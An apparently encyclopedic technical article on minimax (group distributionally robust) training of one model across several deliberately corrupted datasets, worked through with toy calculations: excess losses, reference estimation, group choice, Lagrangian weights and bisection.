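# Minimising the worst-case loss across several corrupted datasets

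## One model for several kinds of corrupted data

Worst-case training is a machine-learning method for fitting one model to data that may be corrupted in several known ways. For example, a system that reads characters may receive photographs with patterned backgrounds from one source and grainy, low-resolution images from another. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the data, which can be low even when the error on one kind of corruption is very high. Worst-case training minimises the error on whichever kind of corruption the model handles worst.

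Using a separate model for each kind of corruption means that somebody has to know what has happened to every incoming image and maintain all the models. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Optimization over Multiple Domains*, started from a cloud service that keeps one digit-reading model for all its customers, some of whom send handwriting and others house numbers. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, give the same reason for using one model in hospitals, where patients arrive with different sets of test results and every extra model adds monitoring costs.

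### Losses, datasets and the average

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. Training means choosing θ to minimise a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. For classifiers, the usual loss on one example is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The loss on a dataset is the mean loss over its examples.

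A dataset is a finite sample from a distribution, the random process that produces examples. The loss on the dataset estimates the expected loss on the distribution. The mathematics below uses expected losses, so with finite data its results are only as accurate as these estimates.

A corruption is a known way of altering the inputs, such as adding noise, shrinking the image or changing its background. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a paper on image recognition, treats it as a function that changes the image but not the label, so a blurred 7 is still labelled 7. Applying m corruptions to one clean dataset gives m datasets, m distributions and m losses, L_1(θ) to L_m(θ). Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017) set up their corrupted-digit task this way in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*. They treat each corruption as a black box, which means the trainer must be able to apply it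 but needs no formula for it. Anyone who also expects clean inputs should include "no change" as one of the m corruptions.

Ordinary training then minimises the average loss,

(1/m) · (L_1(θ) + … + L_m(θ)).

The training objective in *Suppress and Diversify* is of this type, an expected loss over randomly drawn corruptions. An average is a sensible target if its proportions match those in the data the model will be used on, but these are often unknown. Konti and colleagues observe that the proportions in a clinical dataset reflect which tests doctors ordered during data collection, and that this practice changes. A low average also doesn't ensure a low loss on every dataset. If the losses cannot be negative, the only general limit on the largest is m times the average.

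### The minimax problem

The worst-case loss of a model is the largest of its m losses, max over i of L_i(θ). The minimax problem is to choose θ so that this number is as small as possible:

min over θ of max over i of L_i(θ).

When the m datasets are predefined groups, the literature often calls this group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO.

A toy case with one parameter and three corruptions shows what changes. Let

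L_1(θ) = L_2(θ) = θ² + 0.1 and L_3(θ) = (θ − 1)² + 0.1.

The first two corruptions might be similar kinds of noise, which the model handles best at θ = 0. The third might be a changed background, which it handles best at θ = 1. The 0.1 is error that no choice of θ removes.

The average loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, which gives 4θ + 2(θ − 1) = 0, so θ = 1/3. The largest loss is L_3 until θ reaches 1/2, and it falls as θ rises; beyond that point L_1 and L_2 are the largest, and they rise with θ. The worst-case loss is therefore lowest where the curves cross, so the minimax solution is θ = 1/2.

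| Training objective | θ | L_1 | L_2 | L_3 | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1/3 | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.544 | 0.322 | 0.544 |
| Minimax | 1/2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The worst-case loss drops by 0.194 and the average loss rises by 0.028. These amounts are specific to this example, and the trade-off can be better or worse on real tasks. But the minimax model can never have a lower average loss than the model that minimises the average.

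The example also deliberately includes a near-duplicate loss, L_2. Deleting it moves the minimiser of the average from 1/3 to 1/2, because noise then accounts for one of two losses instead of two of three. The minimax solution does not change. Unlike the maximum, the average therefore depends on how many similar corruptions are included.

### The same problem written with weights

The maximum over m losses has a second form, which most of the theory and most of the training algorithms use. Take weights w_1 to w_m, non-negative numbers that sum to one. Then for any fixed θ,

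max over i of L_i(θ) = max over w of (w_1 L_1(θ) + … + w_m L_m(θ)).

With θ fixed, the losses are m numbers, and M is the largest of them. Each term w_i L_i(θ) is at most w_i M, and the weights sum to one, so the weighted sum cannot exceed M. It equals M when the dataset with the largest loss has weight one and the others have weight zero.

Geometrically, the possible weights for three losses form a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The weighted sum is linear in the weights, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, where all the weight is on one loss. In the toy case at θ = 1/3, the weighted sum is 0.211 (w_1 + w_2) + 0.544 w_3, which is largest at the corner w_3 = 1. At θ = 1/2 all three losses are equal, so every set of weights attains the maximum.

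The minimax problem therefore becomes

min over θ of max over w of (w_1 L_1(θ) + … + w_m L_m(θ)).

Chen and colleagues and Qian and colleagues both write the problem in this form, which Qian and colleagues derive from a version with a slack variable (an extra variable that every loss must stay below). The form is useful in practice because fixing the weights leaves a weighted training problem that standard software already handles, whereas the maximum over i switches abruptly from one dataset to another as θ changes.

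### What a low worst-case loss guarantees

The weights can also be read as probabilities. Suppose each image the model receives in use is drawn by picking corruption i with probability w_i, then picking an image from that corruption's distribution. The images then follow a mixture of the m distributions. Because each loss is an expected value, the model's loss on this mixture is exactly w_1 L_1(θ) + … + w_m L_m(θ), which is at most the worst-case loss by the argument above.

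If a model's loss is at most 0.35 on each of the m distributions, its loss is at most 0.35 on every mixture of them, whatever the proportions and however they drift after deployment. The bound is tight, since a deployment that consists entirely of the worst corruption attains it. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, state that for every predictor, the worst loss over all mixtures equals the worst loss over the training distributions. The minimax model therefore also has the lowest worst-case loss when the mixture is unknown. They prove the same equality for the excess loss, which is a model's loss minus the lowest loss attainable on the same data. The excess loss on a mixture can be less than the weighted sum of the separate excess losses but never more, because one model for the whole mixture cannot do better than a separate best model for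 each part.

The minimax guarantee covers the worst mixture of corruptions, so the average-trained model may still do better on a particular mixture. In the toy case, let p be the share of inputs in use that have the third corruption, changed backgrounds. The average-trained model has loss 0.211 + 0.333p and the minimax model has loss 0.35 at any p, so the average-trained model is better when p is below 5/12, or about 42%. Someone confident that changed backgrounds will make up a tenth of the inputs has no reason, on these numbers, to prefer the minimax model.

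The argument gives no guarantee for data outside the mixtures. A mixture of noise and shrinking contains some noisy images and some shrunken ones, but no image that is both and none with twice the noise. If such inputs are likely, they need their own dataset on the list. On a corruption missing from the list, the minimax model can even do worse than the average-trained model. When a fourth loss, (θ + 1)² + 0.1, is added to the toy case after training, the average-trained model has a loss of 1.88 on it and the minimax model 2.35.

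Freni and colleagues extend the guarantee to some distributions that are not mixtures, provided that the inputs have the same distribution everywhere and only the relation between input and answer varies. Corruptions change the distribution of inputs and keep that relation the same, so the extension does not help here.

The argument also relies on the loss on a mixture of datasets being the weighted sum of the losses on each. This holds for expected values, but generally not for ratios of two expected values, such as the share of a detector's alarms that are false. Suppose a detector raises 50 alarms on 100 noisy images, 5 of them false, and 5 alarms on 100 shrunken images, 4 of them false. The two ratios are 0.1 and 0.8, and their equally weighted average is 0.45. On the two sets together, however, 9 of 55 alarms are false, a ratio of about 0.16.

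Fries, Reichstein and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Worst-case low-rank approximations* about a ratio from data compression, the reconstruction error divided by the total variance. They conclude that the standard guarantee over mixtures no longer holds. The standard proof does fail, but the bound still holds whenever the denominators are positive, because the mixture's ratio is still an average of the separate ratios, with different weights. To get the new weights, each w_i is multiplied by the i-th denominator and the results are rescaled to sum to one. In the detector's case the weights become 50/55 and 5/55, which gives the correct value of 0.16. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so 0.8 is still a valid upper bound. The theorem that Fries and colleagues prove for their normalised losses also covers every mixture. However, w no longer represents the proportions in use,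 and training on a mixture is no longer equivalent to minimising the weighted sum of the losses. If a denominator can change sign, the bound can fail as well.

### Neighbouring problems and origins

Three other problems have similar names. Adversarial training on one kind of perturbation takes its maximum separately for each example. One method in *From Snow to Rain* (2026), for instance, draws several variants of an image and keeps the one with the highest loss. The minimax problem here instead takes the maximum over m whole-dataset averages. Robustness to poisoned training data concerns an attacker who tampers with the training set. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) include this threat in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, their catalogue for the US standards agency NIST. In the problem here, the person training the model applies the corruptions deliberately and keeps the labels correct.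 Much of distributionally robust optimisation guards against every distribution within a chosen distance of one reference distribution, whereas here the user supplies a list of distributions and has no distance to set.

The ball and the list both come from operations research. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the field to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. In 1973 Soyster proposed optimising against the worst value in a set, without using probabilities. Balls around observed data followed in the 2010s. They suit small, unstructured shifts, but are less suited to changes in subgroup proportions. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) points out that a population with the same subgroups in new proportions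 can lie far from the original by the usual distances, so a small ball misses it. The set of all mixtures of those subgroups contains it by construction. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) also argues that finding the worst case over a ball requires searching infinitely many distributions, while finding it over mixtures reduces to checking a finite list.

Earlier work on minimising a maximal loss had mostly assumed convex losses, for which every local minimum is also a global one, but the losses of neural networks are not convex in their parameters. In 2017, Chen and colleagues instead assumed only that some procedure can approximately minimise any weighted sum of the losses, and they used corrupted images as their test case. A year later, Qian's group dropped the assumption that such a procedure exists, but their convergence guarantee is weaker. For non-convex models, it ensures that training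 approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which need not be a minimum.

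## Choosing the losses that enter the maximum

The minimax solution depends on the m losses, which the person training the model has to choose. That person decides which corruptions to include, how finely to divide them, and how to compare losses on datasets that are not equally hard. The comparison needs the most care, because otherwise one noisy dataset can determine the result.

### How a noisy dataset takes over

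In the toy case, every loss included the same 0.1 of error that no choice of θ removes. Suppose now that the changed backgrounds hide parts of some characters, so that this irreducible error is 0.6 on the third dataset:

L_3(θ) = (θ − 1)² + 0.6.

Adding a constant to a loss doesn't change its derivative, so the best θ for each dataset and the θ that minimises the average loss are the same as before. But the minimax solution moves to the point where L_1 and L_3 now cross. Solving θ² + 0.1 = (θ − 1)² + 0.6 gives θ = 0.75, where all three losses are 0.6625.

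| Constant in L_3 | Minimax θ | All three losses | Excess loss on datasets 1 and 2 | Excess loss on dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.6625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |

With the constant at 0.6, moving from θ = 0.5 to θ = 0.75 lowers L_3 by 0.1875 and raises each of the other losses by 0.3125. With the constant at 1.1, the minimax solution is θ = 1, which is also the result of training on dataset 3 alone. Moving from θ = 0.9 to θ = 1 is an especially bad trade-off, because it lowers L_3 by only 0.01 and raises L_1 and L_2 by 0.19 each.

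Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, describe the same problem for a dataset collected with bad cameras. Worst-case training makes small gains on that dataset and lets performance on all the others fall to about the same level. They prefer to fix the data collection. When the trainer applies the corruptions deliberately, the equivalent is to make them less severe, since there is little point in training on digits too small for anyone to read.

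A dataset can also determine the maximum because its losses are on a larger scale. In the compression problem Fries and colleagues study, a high-variance dataset can have the largest loss even if the method preserves most of its variance. Their normalised losses correct for this, but are no longer in the original units. Classifiers that all use cross-entropy already have losses in the same units, so the noise is usually the bigger problem.

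### Comparing excess losses

The standard remedy for unequal noise is to minimise the largest excess loss. With L_i* for the lowest loss attainable on dataset i, the problem becomes

min over θ of max over i of (L_i(θ) − L_i*).

In the toy case, the excess losses are θ², θ² and (θ − 1)² whatever the constants are, so the solution is always θ = 1/2, with an excess loss of 0.25 on every dataset. But when the constant is 0.6, this model has a raw loss of 0.85 on dataset 3, so its worst-case loss is higher than the minimax model's 0.6625.

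Agarwal and Zhang (2022) analyse this objective in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, where "regret" means the excess loss. In their first example, one distribution always produces the number 0.1 and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model must predict the number as either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error.

| Prediction | Loss on the constant | Loss on the coin flips | Worst-case loss | Largest excess loss |
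|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The randomness of the coin adds 0.25 to the loss of either prediction on the coin flips. Minimising the worst-case loss selects 0.6 over 0.3, which lowers the loss on the coin flips by 0.03 but raises the loss on the constant by 0.21. Minimising the largest excess loss selects 0.3.

Their main theorem shows that, for bounded losses, with high probability the trained model's excess loss on every distribution in the set is at most the lowest worst-case excess loss that any available model achieves, plus a sampling error that shrinks like 1/√n with n training examples. So if some model is nearly the best on all the distributions at once, the trained model will be too. The matching bound for raw losses is weaker when noise levels differ. Suppose the task is to estimate a mean that several Gaussian distributions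 share. Training on excess losses bounds the loss on each distribution by that distribution's variance plus the sampling error, whereas training on raw losses gives a bound of the largest variance plus the same error.

Worst-case loss is sometimes a better criterion than excess loss, as a second example from Agarwal and Zhang shows. Suppose three models have losses of 0, 0.5 and 0.51 on one distribution and 1, 0.9 and 0.4 on another. Their largest excess losses are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51, so the excess-loss criterion selects the second model. Compared with the third model, its loss is 0.01 lower on the first distribution but 0.5 higher on the second. The worst-case loss would have selected the third model, which is arguably the right choice. Excess loss fails here because the first model, despite doing terribly on the second distribution, has zero loss on the first and so sets a reference there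 that no useful shared model can approach.

Excess loss therefore seems the better default when the corruptions destroy different amounts of information. Raw loss makes more sense when the datasets retain about the same amount of information, or when a high loss does the same harm whether or not it was avoidable.

### Estimating the best attainable losses

Using excess losses requires estimating L_1* to L_m*, usually by training one extra model per dataset. *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024) does this in a first stage and solves the minimax problem in a second. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) instead estimates the lowest losses during training and shows that the resulting bias can be controlled. DoReMi, a method for choosing the mix of text in a language model's training data, takes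 its reference losses from a single small model.

Konti and colleagues estimate the references for their hospital data by nested cross-validation. They split a group's patients into several parts and hold one part out. They use cross-validation on the remaining patients to choose an architecture, train it on those same patients, and measure its loss on the held-out part. They repeat this for each part, and the reference is the average of the held-out losses. Choosing and evaluating an architecture on the same patients would make the estimate too low. They then subtract a margin for sampling error, because a reference that is too high would hide some of a group's excess loss.

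Adding the same amount to every reference leaves the solution unchanged, so only differences between the references' errors matter. In the toy case, setting the third reference too low by δ moves the solution from θ = 1/2 to θ = 1/2 + δ/2, so an error of 0.1 gives θ = 0.55. Using raw losses is equivalent to making all the references equal. With a constant of 0.6 in L_3, this is an error of 0.5 and gives the θ = 0.75 found earlier.

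The results on real data are mixed. Konti and colleagues compared training on excess loss with training on raw loss, using the same architecture and none of their method's other components. On a national health survey, the largest excess loss was 0.264 with excess-loss training and 0.275 with raw-loss training. On breast images, the figures were 0.165 and 0.177. But on heart-disease data from four hospitals, training on excess loss was clearly worse, at 0.276 against 0.197. The likely cause is the Swiss hospital, which had only 123 patients. Its margin was so wide that it lowered the reference from 0.238 to 0.076, making the hospital appear to have far more room for improvement than it had. Konti and colleagues report no significance tests for these differences. They did find a clear advantage for excess loss in synthetic experiments where they knew the true references.

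Deliberately corrupted data should be easier to handle than hospital data. If all m datasets come from the same clean images, they are the same size, their margins should be similar, and most of the error in the margins should cancel.

The references are also worth checking before minimax training. A shared model cannot do better on a dataset than the best model for that dataset, so if a reference is already unacceptable, no choice of weights will help. Słowik and Bottou advise stopping there to check whether the problem lies in the data or the model. However, a shared model can beat an *estimated* reference, because a small dataset may not be enough to train a good model on its own. On the breast images, accuracy on the worst group was 41.4% with separate models and 62.2% with the full shared method of Konti and colleagues. In such cases the estimated reference loss is too high and needs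 lowering.

Słowik and Bottou allow any constants r_i in place of L_i*, which lets the trainer set how much loss is acceptable on each dataset. They also prove that ordinary weighted training is a special case. If θ* minimises a weighted sum of the losses and r_i = L_i(θ*), then every difference L_i − r_i is zero at θ*. No other model can make all the differences negative, because its weighted sum would then be below the minimum, so θ* also solves the minimax problem. For instance, the average-trained model in the original toy case solves the minimax problem with constants of 0.211, 0.211 and 0.544. Almost any compromise between the datasets can therefore be a minimax solution for some choice of constants, so somebody still has to decide which compromise is acceptable.

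*Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) gives an alternative that needs no references. It replaces the maximum with the average of the k highest losses, so that a single outlying distribution cannot dominate. This is the worst-case loss when k = 1 and the average loss when k = m. In the toy case, k = 2 gives θ = 1/2 for all three constants in the table. This matches the excess-loss solution partly by luck, but in general the constants have no effect on the solution while the same datasets make up the top k. However, the noisy dataset always occupies one of the k places.

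### Outliers and wrong labels

A few bad examples can have the same effect as noise throughout a dataset. *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness* (2024) points out that outliers or wrong labels can raise a whole group's loss and keep the model from fitting the other groups.

Suppose a digit classifier gives the true digit a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally among the other nine. Its cross-entropy loss is 0.01 on a correctly labelled image and 6.8 on a mislabelled one. If 5% of the labels are wrong, its mean loss rises from 0.01 to 0.35. When those errors are random, no model can achieve less than about 0.31 on new data with the same kind of errors, so the classifier's excess loss is only about 0.04. Subtracting a good reference loss would therefore remove most of the increase caused by the wrong labels.

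If all the datasets are corrupted copies of the same images, they share the same wrong labels. All m losses then rise by similar amounts, and the minimax solution may hardly change. Wrong labels are more dangerous when the datasets come from different sources.

The other approach is to remove the suspicious examples. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) studied worst-case training without known groups, which emphasises the individual examples with the highest losses. On 5,049 records from a dataset for predicting reoffending, worst-case training performed worse than ordinary training and its accuracy fluctuated. They then removed 1,000 high-loss records in five rounds, and worst-case training became stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels brought the problems back, but changed the results of ordinary training only slightly.

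Their method trims the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses from each training batch and applies worst-case training to the rest. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, accuracy on the worst of 16 groups was 53.9% with ordinary training, 66.4% with one form of worst-case training and 72.2% with trimming added. On online comments, the corresponding figures were 64.6%, 63.9% and 68.0%, but the uncertainty was large enough to make the benefit less clear. The best ε on CelebA was 0.005, and larger values eventually reduced both average and worst-group accuracy.

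Trimming removes high-loss examples whether they are mislabelled or merely hard. When there are several corruptions, the trainer should at least trim each dataset separately. If the trainer pooled the images first, most of the discarded ones would come from the worst corruption, where worst-case training is supposed to improve performance.

More recent work has proper guarantees, but for a narrower class of models. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) let an adversary replace a fraction ε of the training data with anything. They treat this contamination separately from the change in distribution the model faces in use. Their algorithm replaces certain averages over the training inputs with robust estimates that a few bad points cannot move far. The error in the worst-case objective is then at most of order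 √ε, so four times as much contamination doubles the bound. The result covers generalised linear models with convex losses and a ball of distributions around the clean one, but not neural networks or a list of datasets.

### Choosing and checking the groups

A natural way to choose groups is to train an ordinary model and look for groups on which it does badly. Fries and colleagues recommend comparing losses across datasets in this way to find differences worth investigating, but a difference in loss doesn't show that worst-case training will help. If L_3 in the toy case were θ² + 0.6, it would exceed L_1 by 0.5 at every θ, but θ = 0 would still be the best choice for all three datasets.

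In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of groups matters. In one of their four tasks, a model classified digits as odd or even. The background colour matched the answer in 87.5% of the training images (95% for one digit colour and 80% for the other). In the test images, neither colour was related to the answer. An ordinary model learned to use the background. Its test accuracy differed by 19 points between the digit colours and by less than one point between the backgrounds, so digit colour looked like the obvious way to form groups.

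It was the wrong choice. Across the four tasks and four training methods, grouping by the attribute that corresponds to digit colour made results worse than ordinary training in 10 of 16 experiments. The groups that worked combined the background with the correct answer. They even worked better for the digit colours themselves. Averaged over group DRO and a simple resampling method, accuracy on the worse of the two digit-colour groups (or their equivalents in the other tasks) was as follows:

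| Groups used in training | Accuracy on the worse group |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.705 |
| Digit colour | 0.694 |
| Random groups | 0.693 |
| Background and answer | 0.779 |
| Background, answer and digit colour | 0.792 |

The choice of groups matters because it determines which mixtures reweighting can produce. Changing the weights of the two digit colours hardly weakens the link between background and answer, because the link is strong in both groups. Weighting the combinations of background and answer can remove the link. Alloula and colleagues use this to build a check that needs no training. They specify the distribution expected in use, then calculate how close a weighted mixture of the groups can get to it. This distance predicted test performance well, with absolute correlations between 0.73 and 0.97. The check requires a fairly good idea of the data the model will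 be used on.

Each deliberate corruption should be applied to the whole clean dataset. If patterned backgrounds appeared mainly behind even digits, the model could learn to predict the label from the pattern, and changing the weight of the whole dataset would not remove that shortcut.

With almost no extra computation, the trainer can also check which corruptions conflict by running each reference model on every other dataset and computing the excess losses. In the toy case, the best model for dataset 1 has an excess loss of 0 on dataset 2 but 1 on dataset 3. The first two corruptions therefore don't compete, and minimax training has to resolve the conflict between them and the third.

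How finely to divide a corruption depends on whether averaging could hide a high loss. If mild noise has a loss of 0.1 and severe noise a loss of 0.7, an equal mixture has a loss of 0.4, so another dataset may set the maximum even if its loss is below 0.7. Listing the two levels separately prevents this, since the loss of 0.7 then enters the maximum directly. But it requires another reference, and if the comparison uses raw losses, a nearly unreadable level is more likely to determine the maximum.

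Alloula and colleagues found that finer groups made no significant difference. However, most of their finer groups were random halves of existing ones, which have the same expected loss as the original group. Their result suggests that unnecessary divisions do little harm, but it is weaker evidence about divisions that isolate a much harder part of the data.

### Corruptions left off the list

Any fixed list of corruptions will omit some, and the guarantee over mixtures does not apply to those. There is some evidence that worst-case training can still help. Fries and colleagues fitted their compression method to climate measurements from five regions of the world and tested it on the others. Across 20 choices of regions, a version based on rescaled excess losses improved the worst-case result by a median of 25.6% on the regions used for fitting and 16.6% on the new ones. Average performance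 on the fitted regions worsened by a median of 7.5%. However, the differences between regions are natural, and a new image corruption might have less in common with those on the list than a new region has with the fitted ones.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tunes 40 pretrained networks to classify images under one type of tiny adversarial change to the pixels. It then measures their accuracy on changes they weren't trained on, both other adversarial changes and common corruptions such as noise, blur and compression. Over 1,440 training configurations, convolutional networks with supervised pretraining on large datasets often did best, and updating all of a network's parameters worked better than updating only the last layer. The starting network therefore deserves attention as well as the corruptions. The study doesn't compare different lists of training corruptions, but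 it cites earlier findings that robustness to artificial corruptions predicts robustness to natural changes only weakly, and does so better when the artificial corruptions are more varied. That is some reason to prefer a varied list to many versions of the same corruption.

Słowik and Bottou recommend treating the first deployment as an experiment. The team collects the examples on which the model does worst and looks for a kind of data missing from the list. If it finds one, it adds a dataset, estimates a new reference and trains again.

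## Rewriting the problem with a slack variable

The minimax problem also has a constrained form, in which an extra variable t replaces the maximum:

minimise t over θ and t, subject to L_i(θ) ≤ t for i = 1, …, m.

The slack variable t is also called the epigraph variable, because the points on or above a function's graph form its epigraph. *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes t as the level of robustness the solution provides on every dataset.

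For a fixed θ, the constraints hold exactly when t is at least the largest loss, so the smallest permitted t is max over i of L_i(θ). Minimising over t first therefore leaves the minimax problem. So the two problems have the same solutions θ, and at a solution, t equals the worst-case loss.

In the toy case, with θ on the horizontal axis and t on the vertical axis, the permitted points lie on or above both parabolas. The lowest permitted point is where the parabolas cross, at θ = 1/2 and t = 0.35. The maximum of the two losses has a kink there, but each constraint is smooth, so standard methods for constrained problems apply. For excess losses, the constraints become L_i(θ) − L_i* ≤ t and the rest of the argument is the same.

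### The multipliers are the weights

The standard way to handle constraints is to give each one a non-negative price λ_i, its Lagrange multiplier, and add the priced violations to the objective. The result is the Lagrangian:

t + λ_1 (L_1(θ) − t) + … + λ_m (L_m(θ) − t).

Collecting the terms in t gives

(1 − λ_1 − … − λ_m) t + λ_1 L_1(θ) + … + λ_m L_m(θ).

We now hold the multipliers fixed and minimise over t, which can be any real number. If the multipliers sum to less than one, a very negative t makes the expression as low as we like. If they sum to more than one, a very large t does the same. A finite minimum is possible only if they sum to exactly one. In that case t drops out and leaves a weighted sum of the losses, so the multipliers are the weights w_1 to w_m.

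Finding the best multipliers is called the dual problem:

max over w of min over θ of (w_1 L_1(θ) + … + w_m L_m(θ)).

This is the weighted form of the minimax problem with the order of min and max reversed. A weighted sum of the losses never exceeds the largest of them, so for any weights, the lowest weighted sum is at most the lowest worst-case loss. If the losses are convex, the best weights make the two equal. For neural networks, a gap can remain, which affects what to deploy.

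In the toy case, with p = w_3, the weighted sum is (1 − p)θ² + p(θ − 1)² + 0.1. Its minimum over θ is 0.1 + p(1 − p), at θ = p. That minimum is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals the minimax value, 0.35. So λ_3 = 1/2, and λ_1 and λ_2 can split the other half in any proportion, because L_1 and L_2 are the same function.

Average training corresponds to p = 1/3 and gives 0.322. If the training found the true minimum, this result alone is enough to show that no model can have a worst-case loss below 0.322. The average-trained model's worst-case loss is 0.544, so minimax training can lower it by at most 0.222, not much more than the 0.194 it achieves.

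The multipliers describe how the optimal t responds when constraints are loosened. If the third constraint is loosened to L_3(θ) ≤ t + 0.01, the optimal t falls by about 0.005. Loosening only the first constraint changes nothing, since L_2 still has to stay below t, but loosening the first two together also lowers t by about 0.005. By the same calculation, a small error in one reference loss changes the optimal worst-case excess loss by roughly the error times that dataset's weight, so it makes sense to put the most effort into the reference losses of heavily weighted datasets.

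### Which losses can carry weight

At the solution of a convex problem, only losses equal to t can have positive weight, a property called complementary slackness. Let θ* and t* be the solution and w the best weights. The weighted sum of the losses at θ* is at least its minimum over all θ, which equals t*. Every loss is at most t* and the weights sum to one, so positive weight on a loss below t* would make the weighted sum smaller than t*, which is a contradiction.

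The toy case with different constants in L_3 shows how the weights behave when one dataset is noisier:

| Constant in L_3 | Minimax θ | L_1 and L_2 | L_3 | w_1 + w_2 | w_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.6625 | 0.6625 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.6 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row L_1 and L_2 are below t, so their weights have to be zero. In the row above they equal t and still have zero weight, so equality with t permits a positive weight but doesn't guarantee one. If a single dataset has a weight near one, its noise may be determining the result.

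Wang and colleagues treat a larger weight as a sign that a dataset is more important. That is reasonable for a high weight, but a low weight is harder to interpret. A corruption with zero weight may be easy, or another dataset may already impose the same restriction on θ. In the toy case, w_1 can be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on how much weight the first dataset's near-duplicate gets.

### Searching for the level by bisection

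The constrained form also suggests a search over t. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, mention this option, which requires solving a series of constrained problems. The trainer fixes a level c and asks whether any θ keeps every loss at or below it. If so, the lowest worst-case loss is at most c, and otherwise it is above c. Each answer halves the interval that contains it. In the original toy case, starting from the interval between 0 and 1:

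| Level c | Values of θ that keep all losses at or below c | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.368 to 0.632 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | None | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 0.476 to 0.524 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | None | 0.3125 to 0.375 |

Ten steps would narrow the interval to less than 0.001. The hard part is answering the question at each step. One suitable θ is enough for a "yes", but a training run that finds none doesn't prove that none exists. A weighted sum of the losses can sometimes prove this. With weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the lowest possible sum in the toy case is 0.35, which is above c = 0.3125 and so rules it out. For a neural network, this proof requires knowing the true minimum of the weighted sum, and there may be no weights that rule out an unattainable level.

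Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, hoped to use bisection to avoid a different difficulty. Their problem is to choose a policy with a low worst-case cost over several environments while keeping other worst-case costs within limits. They showed that gradient descent on the Lagrangian can get stuck at a bad policy because the gradients of the objective and the constraint cancel. They proposed fixing a threshold for the cost and descending on the larger of the cost's excess over the threshold and the constraint violation, so that each step uses only one gradient. An erratum has since withdrawn the proof that this avoids bad local minima, and with it the paper's main guarantee. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that even deciding whether any policy meets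 the limits is NP-hard for a standard class of these problems, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

For the plain minimax problem, checking whether one loss level is achievable is about as hard as minimising the maximum directly, so ten rounds of bisection could require ten full training runs. A single check may be enough if someone has already decided what loss is acceptable.

Bisection is also useful when the losses are ratios, such as the share of a detector's alarms that are false. For a fixed c, requiring this share to be at most c is the same as requiring

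(rate of false alarms) − c · (rate of alarms) ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is an expected value, so it can enter a weighted sum like any other loss. If c were the variable t, t would not drop out of the Lagrangian, because it would be multiplied by the alarm rate. In the earlier example, 5 of the 50 alarms on noisy images were false, as were 4 of the 5 on shrunken images. At c = 0.5, the left-hand side, in numbers of alarms, is 5 − 25 = −20 for the noisy images and 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 for the shrunken images, so the detector fails on the shrunken images.

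### Attaching further constraints

The main advantage of the constrained form is that it can include other requirements. Suppose the loss on the first dataset must also stay at or below 0.26, perhaps because most users send that kind of image. The Lagrangian gains a term μ(L_1(θ) − 0.26), with multiplier μ. The terms in t are the same as before, so λ_1 to λ_m still sum to one, but μ can be any non-negative number.

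In the toy case, the new limit means θ can be at most 0.4. The solution is θ = 0.4, where L_3 is 0.46 and the other two losses are 0.26. Only L_3 equals t, so λ_3 = 1. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives 2(0.4 − 1) + 2 · 0.4 · μ = 0, so μ = 1.5. Relaxing the limit by 0.01 would therefore lower the worst-case loss by about 0.015.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021) add a limit of this kind to adversarial training in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*. They look for the most robust classifier among those whose loss on clean images is at most a chosen number. A cap on the average loss works the same way.

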